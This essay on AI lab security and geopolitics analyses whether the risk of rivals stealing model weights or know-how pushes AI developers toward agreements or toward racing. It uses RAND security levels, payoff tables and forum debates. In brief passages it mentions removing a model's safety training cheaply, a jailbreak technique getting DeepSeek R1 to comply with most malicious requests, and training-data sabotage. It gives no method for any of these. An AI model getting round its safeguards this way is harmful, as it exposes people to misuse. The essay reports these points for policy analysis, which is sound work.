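# Mutual vulnerability to theft as a pressure toward coordination among AI developers

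## What can be stolen from an AI developer

Rival AI developers are mutually vulnerable to theft when each can steal the other's advances soon after they are made. Some argue that developers in this position have more reason to agree on limits, because none can count on keeping a lead. Others argue that theft spreads dangerous capabilities and closes the gap between rivals, which makes agreements harder to reach and keep.

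Both arguments depend on what a thief gets. The obvious targets are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies and state projects that build the most capable AI models of their time. A rival can steal the finished model or the know-how behind it, or copy some of the model's abilities from its answers. These kinds of theft differ a good deal in who can carry them out and in how much the thief still has to supply.

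### The model, the know-how and the answers

A trained model is a very large file of learned numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. RAND, an American research institute with long ties to national security work, considers the weights the asset most worth guarding. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that they combine the data, research and compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run models) that went into training. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that work and expense, and needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure the numbers fit into, and compute to run the model. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights, and can run the model at an estimated cost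 of less than half a cent per 750 words or so.

Running a stolen model takes little computing hardware for one user, but far more for a state that wants many copies at work. Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, an essay from soon after the release of GPT-4.5, writes that most computing hardware runs models rather than training them. If so, a country short of chips would get less out of a stolen model than the country that built it.

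Stolen weights also come without their developer's controls. Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team who directs the non-profit Palisade Research, said in his 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that his group had stripped the safety training from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, for a few hundred dollars.

Thieves can also take a developer's know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), defines algorithmic insights as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight can be as large as a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code or short enough to state in a sentence or two. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms together halved the compute that a language model needed for a given level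 of performance.

Someone who steals a model's weights can use that one model, while someone who steals the insights behind it can build later models too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. If a rival had stolen the method before its inventors published it, the theft would not have given the rival a model to deploy, but the rival could have improved every language model it trained from then on. Such insights are little use to a thief without the compute, data and engineers to apply them, though the thief can still sell them to someone who has these.

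Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another developer's model, needs no break-in, so anyone who can get accounts can try it. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, said six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The copier needs its own model and the compute to train it, and the result may fall short of the original. Brundage's example is R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It trailed OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks, even if it drew on the outputs of OpenAI's o1, which he had not seen anyone demonstrate conclusively.

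### RAND's five security levels

People who argue about whether a developer is "secure" usually have RAND's 2024 scale in mind. Each of its five levels is a set of security measures meant to defeat a particular class of attacker, and each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of one such attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
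| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and the developer's own staff | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with good access |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups on standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state backing |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades |

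RAND says a system at security levels 1 to 4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, or most of them, but a system at level 5, the highest, only "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. Levels 4 and 5 differ less in which country is attacking than in how badly it wants the target. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred level 4 operations a year, but only a handful at level 5. Ladish says level 4 might be enough for a company that is number 400 on China's list, but he expects the top AI companies to be much higher on it.

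The scale measures how well a developer protects its weights, but insights are harder to protect. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers and off every laptop, which RAND asks for as early as level 2. Insights are in code on researchers' machines, in documents and chat messages, and in people's heads. Experts at RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer, the design that underlies modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain insights, six of which are not on the list for weights, including looking over a researcher's shoulder and drawing a researcher out in conversation. The twenty experts they consulted worried most about human intelligence, or spying through personal contact, and even amateurs could use some of the methods they rated feasible, such as exploiting former employees.

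These researchers favour compartmentalisation, which means splitting up the knowledge so that few people hold all of it. Level 5 for insights means no remote work, restrictions on travel, possibly living quarters on site, and nobody working across two of the most sensitive compartments. Research benefits from people combining ideas from different areas, so these restrictions hinder the work that produces the insights. A company might therefore sensibly aim for level 4 on its weights and settle for level 2 on its insights.

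### Where developers stand in late 2026

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can reliably keep out a capable state. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security assessments of the two companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the results put both companies at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, who once worked at the National Security Council and has closely studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully" at that level. Anthropic disputes how these people characterised the assessments, and says that RAND made them without access to its internal systems.

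Anthropic's own account is similar, though. In an August 2026 risk report, which Faisal also cites, the company said two kinds of attacker were "out of scope" for its current protections: sophisticated insiders, and state attackers with chains of previously unknown software flaws. It said no other frontier developer has good enough security against them either.

Earlier guesses by people close to the industry were similar. In February 2024 Ladish put most developers between levels 2 and 3. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk on data centres and model weights, Lisa Thiergart (2025) thought most were finishing level 2 and moving towards 3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of 4. Thiergart co-leads a task force that wants American developers to have the option of level 5. None of these estimates is based on a published audit, so they cannot show small changes. They do suggest that the leading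 companies have not passed level 3 despite nearly three years of investment, during which their models became far more valuable.

As of early December 2026, no theft of a frontier model's weights by a state or a rival company seems to have been publicly confirmed. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently: a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both leaks were public, unlike a rival secretly taking a copy. More recently, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at outside vendors obtained an access key and used Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, beyond their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, but nobody took the weights. Know-how has been taken in at least one well-known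 case, cited by Thiergart, in which a Google engineer left with more than 500 documents on chip design.

The lack of public reports of stolen weights is weak evidence that weights are safe. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. Ladish said in 2024 that he expected that weights or other crucial secrets had already been stolen, though he cited no case.

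### Whether anyone can keep out the strongest states

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5, the highest of its security levels, was "currently not possible." Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

Ladish argues mostly from cost that companies are not on track. Based on RAND's work, he thought the research needed for level 5 might take five years, and he guessed that the whole effort would use about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that spent this much would fall behind competitors that did not. He therefore expected commercial incentives to get companies to level 3, or perhaps 4 in some cases, but no further without government involvement. Thiergart adds constraints that money alone does not remove. Much of the technical staff at American developers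 is foreign, US security clearances take too long for the industry, and few engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert.

Brundage accepts nearly all of this but thinks it is a mistake to despair of protecting weights. Weights run to terabytes, so engineers can build physical and software speed limits into the few cables that leave a data centre. Defence is also easier because almost nobody, including researchers, needs direct access to the weights to use the model. He compares weights to the master keys behind internet encryption, which billions of people rely on and which their holders routinely keep safe, though they would be worth billions to a thief. The aim is to make stealing a model cost more than building one. Governments could fund the security tools and companies could share them, so that no single firm has to pay for everything.

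Ladish and Brundage disagree less than their titles suggest. Both think the problem is solvable, and that companies left to themselves will not solve it. RAND has since moved closer to Brundage's view of the engineering. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a level 5 facility that developers could build today with proven technology. The facility is designed for running trained models, with limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that serves the public and constantly changes its software could not operate under those restrictions.

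Even Brundage, the optimist, suspects that protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would cost too much, because a person can memorize them and pass them on in a sentence. He adds that secrets are only useful with computing hardware, which governments can control more easily. He also sees no easy way to defend against distillation without making the product less useful. These limits matter for the idea of a secure leader, a developer that is ahead and can stop even the strongest states from taking its advances. It seems feasible for a leading developer to secure a finished model, but its methods would probably still leak, and so would some of the model's abilities for as long as it sold access to them.

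### Theft, sabotage and a common thief

When a rival steals from an AI developer, the developer can still run its model and its researchers keep their knowledge. The theft reduces the developer's lead, which is the time a rival would need to match it.

Sabotage leaves the victim with less than it had. An attacker might corrupt the training data or the model itself, perhaps so gradually that the victim notices only disappointing results. Thiergart argues that this danger remains even if China has caught up and has little left to steal. In her view, it would peak once AI systems do much of the work of AI research, because a developer set back then might never recover. A developer that is secure against theft could still be vulnerable to sabotage, because strict limits on what leaves a data centre protect the weights but don't stop tampered material from coming in with the vast amounts of outside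 data that training requires. Proposals for an AI version of mutually assured destruction, which Brundage mentions in passing, rely on the threat of sabotage, in which each side holds back because the other could wreck its project. Whether those proposals are right is therefore little evidence about the effects of theft.

The six firms that the American agencies named in September 2026 were copying from companies that compete with one another. Anthropic gains nothing when a Chinese firm copies OpenAI's abilities, and both American companies have a reason to share information about how to stop the copying. But having a thief in common gives neither of them a reason to make a deal with that thief, so joint action among American companies is poor evidence that two sides that can steal from each other will negotiate.

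It is also unclear how mutual the vulnerability is between American and Chinese developers. Nearly all the evidence above concerns American companies. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their weights, so American rivals have no need to steal them. Those rivals might still want the methods behind the models, or models that Chinese developers keep private. Unless those are valuable, most theft between the two countries is from American developers.

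## The argument that developers who cannot keep their advances must negotiate

Most people who worry about AI risk want developers to protect their models better. A few have asked whether better protection would also make developers race harder. They make the case in forum posts and comment threads, and none of them is sure of it.

Peter Jordan gives a simple version of this argument in *Hot Take*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He imagines two extreme worlds. In the first, anyone can easily steal any trained model, so training brings no profit or military advantage and hardly anybody pays for it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at every kind of intellectual work, would be built only if some rich group thought it good for everyone and funded it as philanthropy. In the second, nobody can steal a model, and whoever gets to AGI first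 "could essentially dominate everyone else", so the incentive to invest and race is huge.

The real world is somewhere between the two. Jordan thinks states could almost certainly steal from the three biggest developers, organised criminals and rival companies possibly could, and most private individuals could not. He expects racing to become more appealing as security improves, because fewer people will be able to steal a developer's advances.

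Oliver Habryka, who helps run the discussion site LessWrong, made a similar argument there in an exchange with Trevor Levin, who posts as tlevin. Levin had written that it was very important to stop anyone stealing a model that could start a dash to superhuman AI. Habryka doubted this and guessed that "the best equilibrium is major nations being able to access competing models".

### How theft could calm a race

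Theft makes winning an AI race worth less, because a developer that spends billions on a model and then loses a copy to its rival has paid for both. Such a developer has no moat, or lasting barrier against competitors, and Habryka calls the lack of moats "a strong disincentive to develop technology". He thinks a country would be less tempted to sprint for AGI if it expected its opponents to catch up almost immediately. Gwern Branwen raises the same problem for supporters of a race in *winning arms races*. If the United States gets to AGI a year or two before China, other countries will know that it can be done, and they can borrow, steal or imitate the American system. Unless the winner has a plan for what happens next, it is hard to see what the lead achieves.

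A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum has pointed out that theft also makes losing less terrible. A state that loses to a secure rival may face a long period in which only the rival has AGI, but that period is short if the state can steal the weights. Better security would therefore raise the stakes by making victory more valuable and defeat worse. The contributor offers this as one plausible effect and does not claim that it is likely or that protecting weights does more harm than good.

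A country that races mainly out of fear may care more about avoiding defeat than about winning the prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the most common fear among supporters of a race is that an authoritarian state will use AGI to dominate the world permanently. A government with that fear might race even if it did not want to dominate anyone itself.

Finally, theft shows each side what the other has, which Habryka thinks is a larger benefit than the lack of a moat. He compares it to knowing how many nuclear weapons an opponent has. Two countries might have equally capable systems while each sees a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If being well behind would be a disaster, each will build faster just in case. Each then sees the other speeding up and speeds up again, though both would rather not. Countries that could check each other's strength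 would have less reason to do this.

Rivals have trouble seeing each other's progress because developers often keep their newest capabilities private for a while. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical study of competing AI firms, assumes that a firm can observe its rival's internal progress only after a lag. A stolen copy would reveal that progress, but Levin replied that it would also give the thief the capability itself, unlike counting a rival's warheads.

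However, learning how capable a rival's model is doesn't necessarily require stealing it. When a commenter in the thread suggested that rivals could give each other limited access to their models, Habryka objected that nobody could be sure they were getting the most powerful model, or getting it at full strength. The commenter replied that good enough verification should be possible with considerable effort, and that spies might even provide it by default. If so, a developer could lock up its weights and still largely preserve the benefit Habryka values most, as long as spies could learn roughly how capable its models were.

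Habryka is also inclined to tolerate some theft because he thinks that if AI kills everyone, the cause will almost certainly be an AI that wanted to, and is very unlikely to be a person misusing one. He therefore worries less about theft by a small group than about a race between large ones. He adds that a small group would need hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of compute to do much harm with a stolen model, though he is unsure of the amount. Jordan leaves misuse out of his argument, and says the case for more security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about misuse. But he suggests that in an obviously insecure world, companies might see more clearly that people would misuse dangerous capabilities, and so decide not to create them.

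Habryka told Levin that he did not know whether protecting models would make racing better or worse. Later, in November 2025, he wrote in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that he did not even know whether good security at Anthropic was good or bad for the world.

### When a leader would rather sign

A made-up example shows how theft could change a developer's willingness to make a deal. Suppose one developer, the leader, is certain to be the first to build a very powerful model. The other, the follower, obtains a copy with probability q, which leaves the two level and is worth 10 to each. If the follower doesn't obtain a copy, the leader gets W = 100 and the follower gets L = −100. An agreement to limit development would be worth 40 to each.

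Without an agreement, the leader can expect 100(1 − q) + 10q, or 100 − 90q. The follower can expect −100(1 − q) + 10q, or −100 + 110q. The gain from winning over losing is the difference between these, (1 − q)(W − L), or 200(1 − q).

| Chance that the follower gets a copy (q) | Leader without a deal | Follower without a deal | Gain from winning over losing | Leader's gain from signing | Follower's gain from signing |
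|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | −100 | 200 | −60 | 140 |
| 50% | 55 | −45 | 100 | −15 | 85 |
| 67% | 40 | −27 | 67 | 0 | 67 |
| 90% | 19 | −1 | 20 | 21 | 41 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

A leader that nobody can steal from gets 100 by going it alone and 40 by signing, so it does better by refusing. The leader prefers to sign only when q is above two thirds. The argument's main claim about secure leaders concerns their willingness to sign, which is separate from how fast they go. For example, the research organisation Forethought says in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that better security would probably reduce racing by giving the United States a larger lead.

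But easier theft also gives the follower less reason to sign. Its no-deal outcome, meaning what it expects if nobody signs, rises from −100 towards 10 as theft gets easier. It still prefers to sign in every row of the table, but its gain from signing falls from 140 to 30. A follower that is sure of getting a copy would therefore make much smaller concessions for an agreement than one with no hope of a copy. It might even refuse to sign if it valued being level more than the leader did. For example, if being level were worth 50 to the follower instead of 10, it would turn down the agreement once q passed 93%, and both developers would want to sign only when q was between 67% and 93%.

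The two-thirds threshold also depends on splitting the benefits of the agreement equally. The agreement is worth 80 in total, so even with no theft, the leader could take 105 and leave the follower with −25. Both would be better off than without a deal, since the follower would otherwise face −100. If the two sides can divide the benefits unevenly, a secure leader might therefore sign, on terms it largely dictates. Theft would then make the terms fairer but would not be necessary for a deal.

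The result also depends on the leader knowing it will win. Two developers who each give themselves an even chance can expect only 10q from racing, so they would sign an agreement worth 40 to each whether or not theft was possible. Theft would slightly weaken their reason to sign. Without theft, a developer turns down the agreement if it puts its chance of winning above 70%. Two rivals who each believed they had an 80% chance would therefore both refuse, although they could not both be right. If q were 50%, both would accept. On these numbers, theft is most useful as a remedy for overconfidence, because it makes winning less attractive whether or not a developer is right about its chances.

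### Losing the motive to race

Habryka, Jordan and the forum contributor write about racing, but none of them argues that developers who cannot keep their advances would negotiate. That step needs additional premises. In Jordan's insecure world, almost nobody trains the models, so there is no race and little to negotiate about.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that countries would do better to cooperate than to race, and their numbers illustrate the difference between not wanting to race and wanting to sign an agreement. They begin with the view they oppose, in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2, and holding back while the other side races 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. They first cut the value of mutual racing to 1, because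 a race makes catastrophe more likely. Then they cut the value of racing alone to 3, because they doubt that the winner could get far enough ahead to dominate the loser.

Theft is one of their reasons for that second cut. A competitor that can use and improve a stolen model may always be able to catch up by stealing the next one. They also think the loser might sabotage the winner's project, and that AI may advance too gradually for any single step to be decisive. After the cut, a country whose rival holds back gets 3 whether it races or not, so they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

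That is right, but in their numbers racing and restraint are equally good if the rival holds back, and racing is better, by 1 to 0, if the rival races. A country that saw even a small chance of its rival racing would still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, and they argue that a country can make its rival less likely to race by holding back itself. Even so, theft removes only the temptation to take advantage of a rival's restraint, not the fear that the rival will take advantage of yours.

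Their numbers arguably understate how much theft helps a country that holds back, because it too could steal the racer's model. If stealing raised its outcome from 0 to above 1, the country would do better to wait and copy than to race. It would then have a reason to hold back even without an agreement, and might prefer to let its rival bear the expense.

### What else a deal needs

Two sides that would both gain from stopping may still fail to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by researchers at MIT and Columbia, models two firms whose research could at any moment cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Neither firm knows whether the other is rational and might stop, or will never stop. With low trust, meaning low odds that the rival is rational, the firms race until the disaster happens. With medium trust, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria, meaning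 neither firm would gain by changing course alone. With high trust, two rational firms may still race forever, but the chance that they do falls with the square of the odds that the rival is rational. At twice the threshold for high trust, that chance is at most one in four.

These results complicate Habryka's hope that seeing a rival's progress would calm a race. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, highlights the finding that transparency is "double-edged". If a firm can quickly find out whether its rival has stopped, it loses less by waiting for the rival to stop first. At medium trust, somewhat better information can therefore destroy the equilibrium in which both stop early. Much better information restores that equilibrium, but an occasional stolen model, already some months old, might not reveal enough to do so.

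The prospect of theft could also help the parties keep an agreement after signing it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares continued cooperation, valued at 1, with the expected value of breaking the agreement first, which depends on the value of winning the race, the chance of winning it, and the risk of a catastrophe worth 0 to both sides. Suppose that winning is worth 2, losing is worth 0, and the risk of catastrophe is 20%. If the others detect the breach quickly, the state that breaks the agreement might have an even chance of winning. It can then expect 0.8 × 0.5 × 2, or 0.8, so it does better to keep the agreement. With a secret head start that raises its chance of winning to 80%, it can expect 1.28 and does better to cheat. But if the prospect of theft cut the value of winning to 1.5, the state could expect only 0.96 with the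 same head start and would do better to cooperate.

A leader that fears theft can spend money on security instead of negotiating. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win the race, argues for this in the "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He is not worried about theft of GPT-4's weights, but he expects superintelligence to decide military competition and wants American developers to be able to protect it from China's intelligence services. In the worked example, a leader facing a 90% chance of theft expects 19 without a deal. Security that cut the chance to 30% would raise this to 73. Even if the leader spent 30 on that security, it would have 43 left, slightly more than the agreement offers. Theft therefore pushes a leader towards negotiation only while good security is unavailable, or too slow or expensive to be worth it. Even a leader that took Aschenbrenner's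 advice might still lose its know-how, which is harder to protect than weights.

For the argument to work, the leader must also believe that its advances will be stolen. Habryka recalls often hearing that it was important to beat China and replying that China would just steal the weights. People then told him he must be wrong, because Anthropic had committed to withstand such attacks. He thinks some of them would have changed their strategies substantially if everyone had known how drastic the security measures would have to be. In the worked example, the leader decides whether to sign based on its own estimate of q, so a leader that trusts its security too much will refuse a deal it ought to take.

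### Jordan's puzzle about investors

Jordan expected several governments, possibly along with rival companies and criminals, to steal AGI as soon as a company built it. Theft on that scale would probably wipe out any return on the investment, so his reasoning seems to imply that nobody would invest much. Yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with the explicit goal of building AGI. Jordan noticed this conflict but could not explain it, and he found investment in open-source models just as mysterious.

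Investors may expect less theft than he does, since no state or rival company is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. They may also expect companies to improve their security before there is any AGI to steal. And they do not seem to think a company needs a long lead to be worth investing in. Brundage wrote in 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in large language models, and several of those companies were raising billions anyway.

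The cost of running models could also protect a developer's income. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes a possible future in which the compute used for training levels off at about the amount GPT-4 needed, while the compute used to run models grows a hundredfold. A thief that ran a stolen model at the scale of a leading developer would then spend much more on running it than it had saved on training.

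Companies and governments also want different things from a lead. If a foreign intelligence service steals a copy of OpenAI's best model and uses it for military research, the United States may lose an advantage it valued highly, while OpenAI may lose no customers. Theft by states could therefore weaken a government's reasons to race but leave its companies' reasons almost unchanged.

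## The argument that theft spreads capability and makes agreements harder

Theft makes a lead less valuable, but it also gives the thief a model that may help build the next one. Levin worries most about the second effect. Once a model can do most of the work of AI research, a rival that steals it is suddenly much closer to superintelligence. Both sides then have more reason to hurry and less time to negotiate.

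### Levin's example of X and Y

Levin imagines two companies or countries, X and Y. X has a model that can automate 90% of AI research. At full speed, X could use it to train a much better model in four months, then use that model to train a basically superintelligent one in another four. Y gets a copy of the first model, and X knows this. Y has a fifth of X's compute, so each step should take Y 20 months.

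Neither side knows these times exactly. X is 80% confident that each of its own steps will take 2 to 8 months and that each of Y's will take 5 to 80 months. Y is 80% confident that each of its own steps will take 10 to 40 months and that each of X's will take 1 to 16 months. If X and Y are countries, each fears that the other will use superintelligence to undermine its nuclear deterrent and take it over. Each country's leaders consider being taken over better than extinction, "but maybe not by that much". Neither side can check whether the other is keeping a promise to spend half its compute on safety.

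Levin concludes that both sides think Y could easily win. However, he compares the ranges for one step, and superintelligence takes two.

| Months needed (80% range) | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| One step, as X sees it | 2–8 | 5–80 |
| One step, as Y sees it | 1–16 | 10–40 |
| Both steps, adding the ends, as X sees it | 4–16 | 10–160 |
| Both steps, adding the ends, as Y sees it | 2–32 | 20–80 |
| Both steps, independent, as X sees it | about 5–14 | about 18–147 |
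| Both steps, independent, as Y sees it | about 4–29 | about 26–71 |

Adding the ends is right if a developer that is slow at the first step is equally slow at the second. The ranges then still overlap, from 10 to 16 months in X's view and from 20 to 32 in Y's. If the two steps are independent, a slow one will often follow a fast one, and the totals vary less. X's ranges then don't overlap at all, and Y's overlap by only about three months. (The last two rows assume lognormal ranges, in which taking half as long as expected is as likely as taking twice as long.)

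Even where the ranges overlap, Y is unlikely to win, because its own work would have to go unusually well while X's went unusually badly. On the same assumptions, Y's chance is about 9% if each developer's two steps are fast or slow together, and a few per cent if they are independent. Both developers start from the same model, so a step that turns out to be hard will probably delay both of them, which makes a win for Y even less likely. "Easily possible" is therefore too strong. X might still race because the stakes are high, to avoid a 5% chance of something almost as bad as extinction.

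In the example, the theft also leaves less time to negotiate. Without it, Y would have needed about 18 months, and probably at least 12, to build a model as good as the stolen one. Levin adds those 12 months to the 5 that Y's next step might take, so X can count on 17 months without the theft and only 5 with it. Counting both of Y's steps gives 22 months without the theft and 10 with it.

The gap is still a year, which can decide whether X has time for safety work. X needs eight months to reach superintelligence at full speed, or 16 if it gives half its compute to safety. It has time for the slower route if it has 22 months but not if it has 10. (If Y's steps are independent, X has about 18 months even after the theft, which is just enough.) So Levin's conclusion mostly holds after the correction, though the theft leaves X less desperate than he suggests.

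Having more time to negotiate does not make X more willing to negotiate. In the payoff example, the leader that nobody could steal from was the one that refused to sign. Levin recognizes this problem. He hopes that X would face enormous pressure to make credible commitments if the world knew almost immediately what it had built, and he is much more worried about an X that works in secret and tries to grab power. He therefore argues for combining security with transparency. A secure leader working in secret might spend all 17 months extending its lead.

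He also says he would want more AGI projects rather than fewer if misaligned AI were unlikely, if people were likely to use AI for coups or invasions, or if being slightly ahead didn't give an attacker a huge advantage. Theft would also matter less if getting from an automated researcher to a catastrophe took a lot of compute.

Habryka had compared access to a rival's model with knowing how many warheads it has. Levin replied that having more warheads barely helps a country build them faster, whereas a stolen model can automate much of AI research. Habryka agreed that this was an important argument against proliferation, and called it "very scary" that more of the world's resources could go into AI research with the leading system. But he expected compute to matter more than weights, which would make AI more like nuclear weapons than Levin thought. Levin then argued that a country with several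 thousand warheads gains almost nothing from more of them, but a country that steals a powerful model and doesn't use it to build a better one may fall far behind a rival that does.

### Theft first and security later

Another commenter in the thread thought the debate should be about when a developer will have extreme security, not whether it will have security at all. In their scenario, a company builds a model for commercial reasons that speeds up AI research about tenfold. Its security is weak, and China steals the model immediately. The US government then secures the company, so China cannot steal later models. But China's own research is now much faster, and the United States races towards AI far smarter than humans to stay ahead. If the security had been ready earlier, the United States would have had a longer lead and a better negotiating position, and could probably have waited longer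 before building such systems.

Aschenbrenner had made an early version of this argument in his 2024 essay. He worried most that China would steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. He expected that both countries would then rush through it with no margin for safety. He also thought the US government would inevitably demand a security crackdown, perhaps only when superintelligence was close. Levin assumes the thief has a fifth of the leader's compute, but Aschenbrenner thought China might be able to build more data centres than the United States, in which case matching the American model could be enough to win.

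One possible benefit of late security is that the developer would have to pause to install the protections. The commenter doubted that the developer would pause, especially if AI was advancing quickly. The pause might also come too early, since it would be more useful once the developer had transformative AI. Aschenbrenner describes the same dilemma as a choice between going ahead, which would hand the model to China, and waiting, which might lose the lead.

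Habryka answered that security good enough to stop a state would not arrive by default. Practically nothing built on modern computers has it, and he thought that protecting a model's weights from states would be "an unprecedented achievement in computer security". He thought attackers had an overwhelming advantage against anything that needs internet access or that thousands of people must be able to access, and he expected both to be true of deployed weights.

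RAND's 2026 design for a level 5 data centre suggests Habryka was too pessimistic about protecting a finished model under tight restrictions. His doubt is more convincing for the model in this scenario, which is harder to protect because it does AI research. That work requires constantly running new code and training new models, and RAND's design depends on fixed software.

The disagreement matters because the effects of theft depend on whether it continues. In the late-security scenario, China gets one model but cannot get the next. Levin's Y also steals one model and then has to do all the training itself. The leader can keep what it builds from then on, so winning is valuable again, and its rival is much closer than before, which is probably the worst combination for an agreement. If Y could keep stealing, it would have each new model soon after X did, and X would gain little by hurrying.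 Habryka's hope that access to each other's models will calm a race therefore requires the access to last. A state that expects its rival to secure its models next year has a reason to race now.

### A model that is safe to have stolen

Zach Stein-Perlman, who has tracked the safety practices of AI companies, argues that making a critical model safe to deploy may be hard, but making it safe even if stolen is much harder. A thief can remove the model's safety training, and need not monitor the model or limit what it can access, as a careful developer would. Only properties that the thief is unlikely to reverse would still protect anyone. The main one is alignment, meaning that the model itself has acceptable goals. Another might be unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from the weights.

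Stein-Perlman concludes that if the leading developer cannot keep critical models from careless actors, almost nothing else matters. People who replied to him thought this went too far. One expected every likely developer of very capable AI to scale up about as fast as it could, so a theft would add another reckless actor but not drastically change the odds. Another hoped that careful developers could keep most of the power even with dangerous systems loose, if they began with most of the world's compute. A third said that a thief would always be behind, but someone answered that the weights could be stolen as soon as training finished.

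His point applies to agreements as well as to single developers. Suppose the United States and China agreed to monitor their most capable models and restrict what the models could do. If a third country had already stolen one of those models, the agreement would not bind that country, and its copy would lack the safeguards. The two governments would have to bring in that country, and anyone else who later stole a model, or accept that their restraint would improve safety less than they had intended.

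### Anthropic's case for a long lead

In May 2026 Anthropic published *2028*, a policy paper that responds to similar concerns with advice for the US government. It describes two ways the AI competition between the United States and China might look in 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic estimated the American lead at the time of publication at several months or more. To extend it, the company wants the government to stop chip smuggling and Chinese use of American chips in foreign data centres, punish distillation, and promote American AI abroad.

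In the paper, Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and says the talks are most likely to be productive while American models are far ahead. It argues that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also expects a long lead to give the United States leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade.

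Anthropic's evidence on Chinese safeguards supports Stein-Perlman's worry about where capabilities spread. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of the previous year. When American government testers used a common technique for bypassing refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

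The paper's figures on compute, however, make a single theft look less dangerous if a government can enforce stronger chip controls. Anthropic cites an estimate that with such controls, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. In Levin's example, that would lengthen each of Y's steps from 20 months to 44.

### What the leader would offer

A lead gives the leader bargaining power. In the payoff example, a follower with no hope of getting a copy would accept very poor terms. Anthropic's claim is plausible if productive engagement means getting China to accept rules that the United States prefers. But an agreement to limit development would also bind the leader, and its lead gives it less reason to sign, even though the same lead makes the follower eager to.

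Anthropic does not specify what the United States would give in return. Two obvious things to trade are chips and access to American models, but the company wants to keep both from Chinese developers. By contrast, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the United States and China lead an agreement to restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. Under their proposal, the United States would offer to stop pulling ahead.

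Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since moved partway towards this. In September, he called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), first through outside evaluators inside each company, then through coordination among democracies, and finally through coordination with authoritarian governments. He wrote that a coordinated plan would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he restated the last step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", which would require China to slow down while it was behind and still could not get the chips.

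A long lead could even make China's agreement unnecessary. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. If the United States were 12 to 24 months ahead, it could delay for much of that time on its own and still reach those capabilities first. With a lead of a few months, it would need China to slow down too. The lead Anthropic wants might therefore make the United States safer while weakening its reason to negotiate.

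### Why the follower would accept

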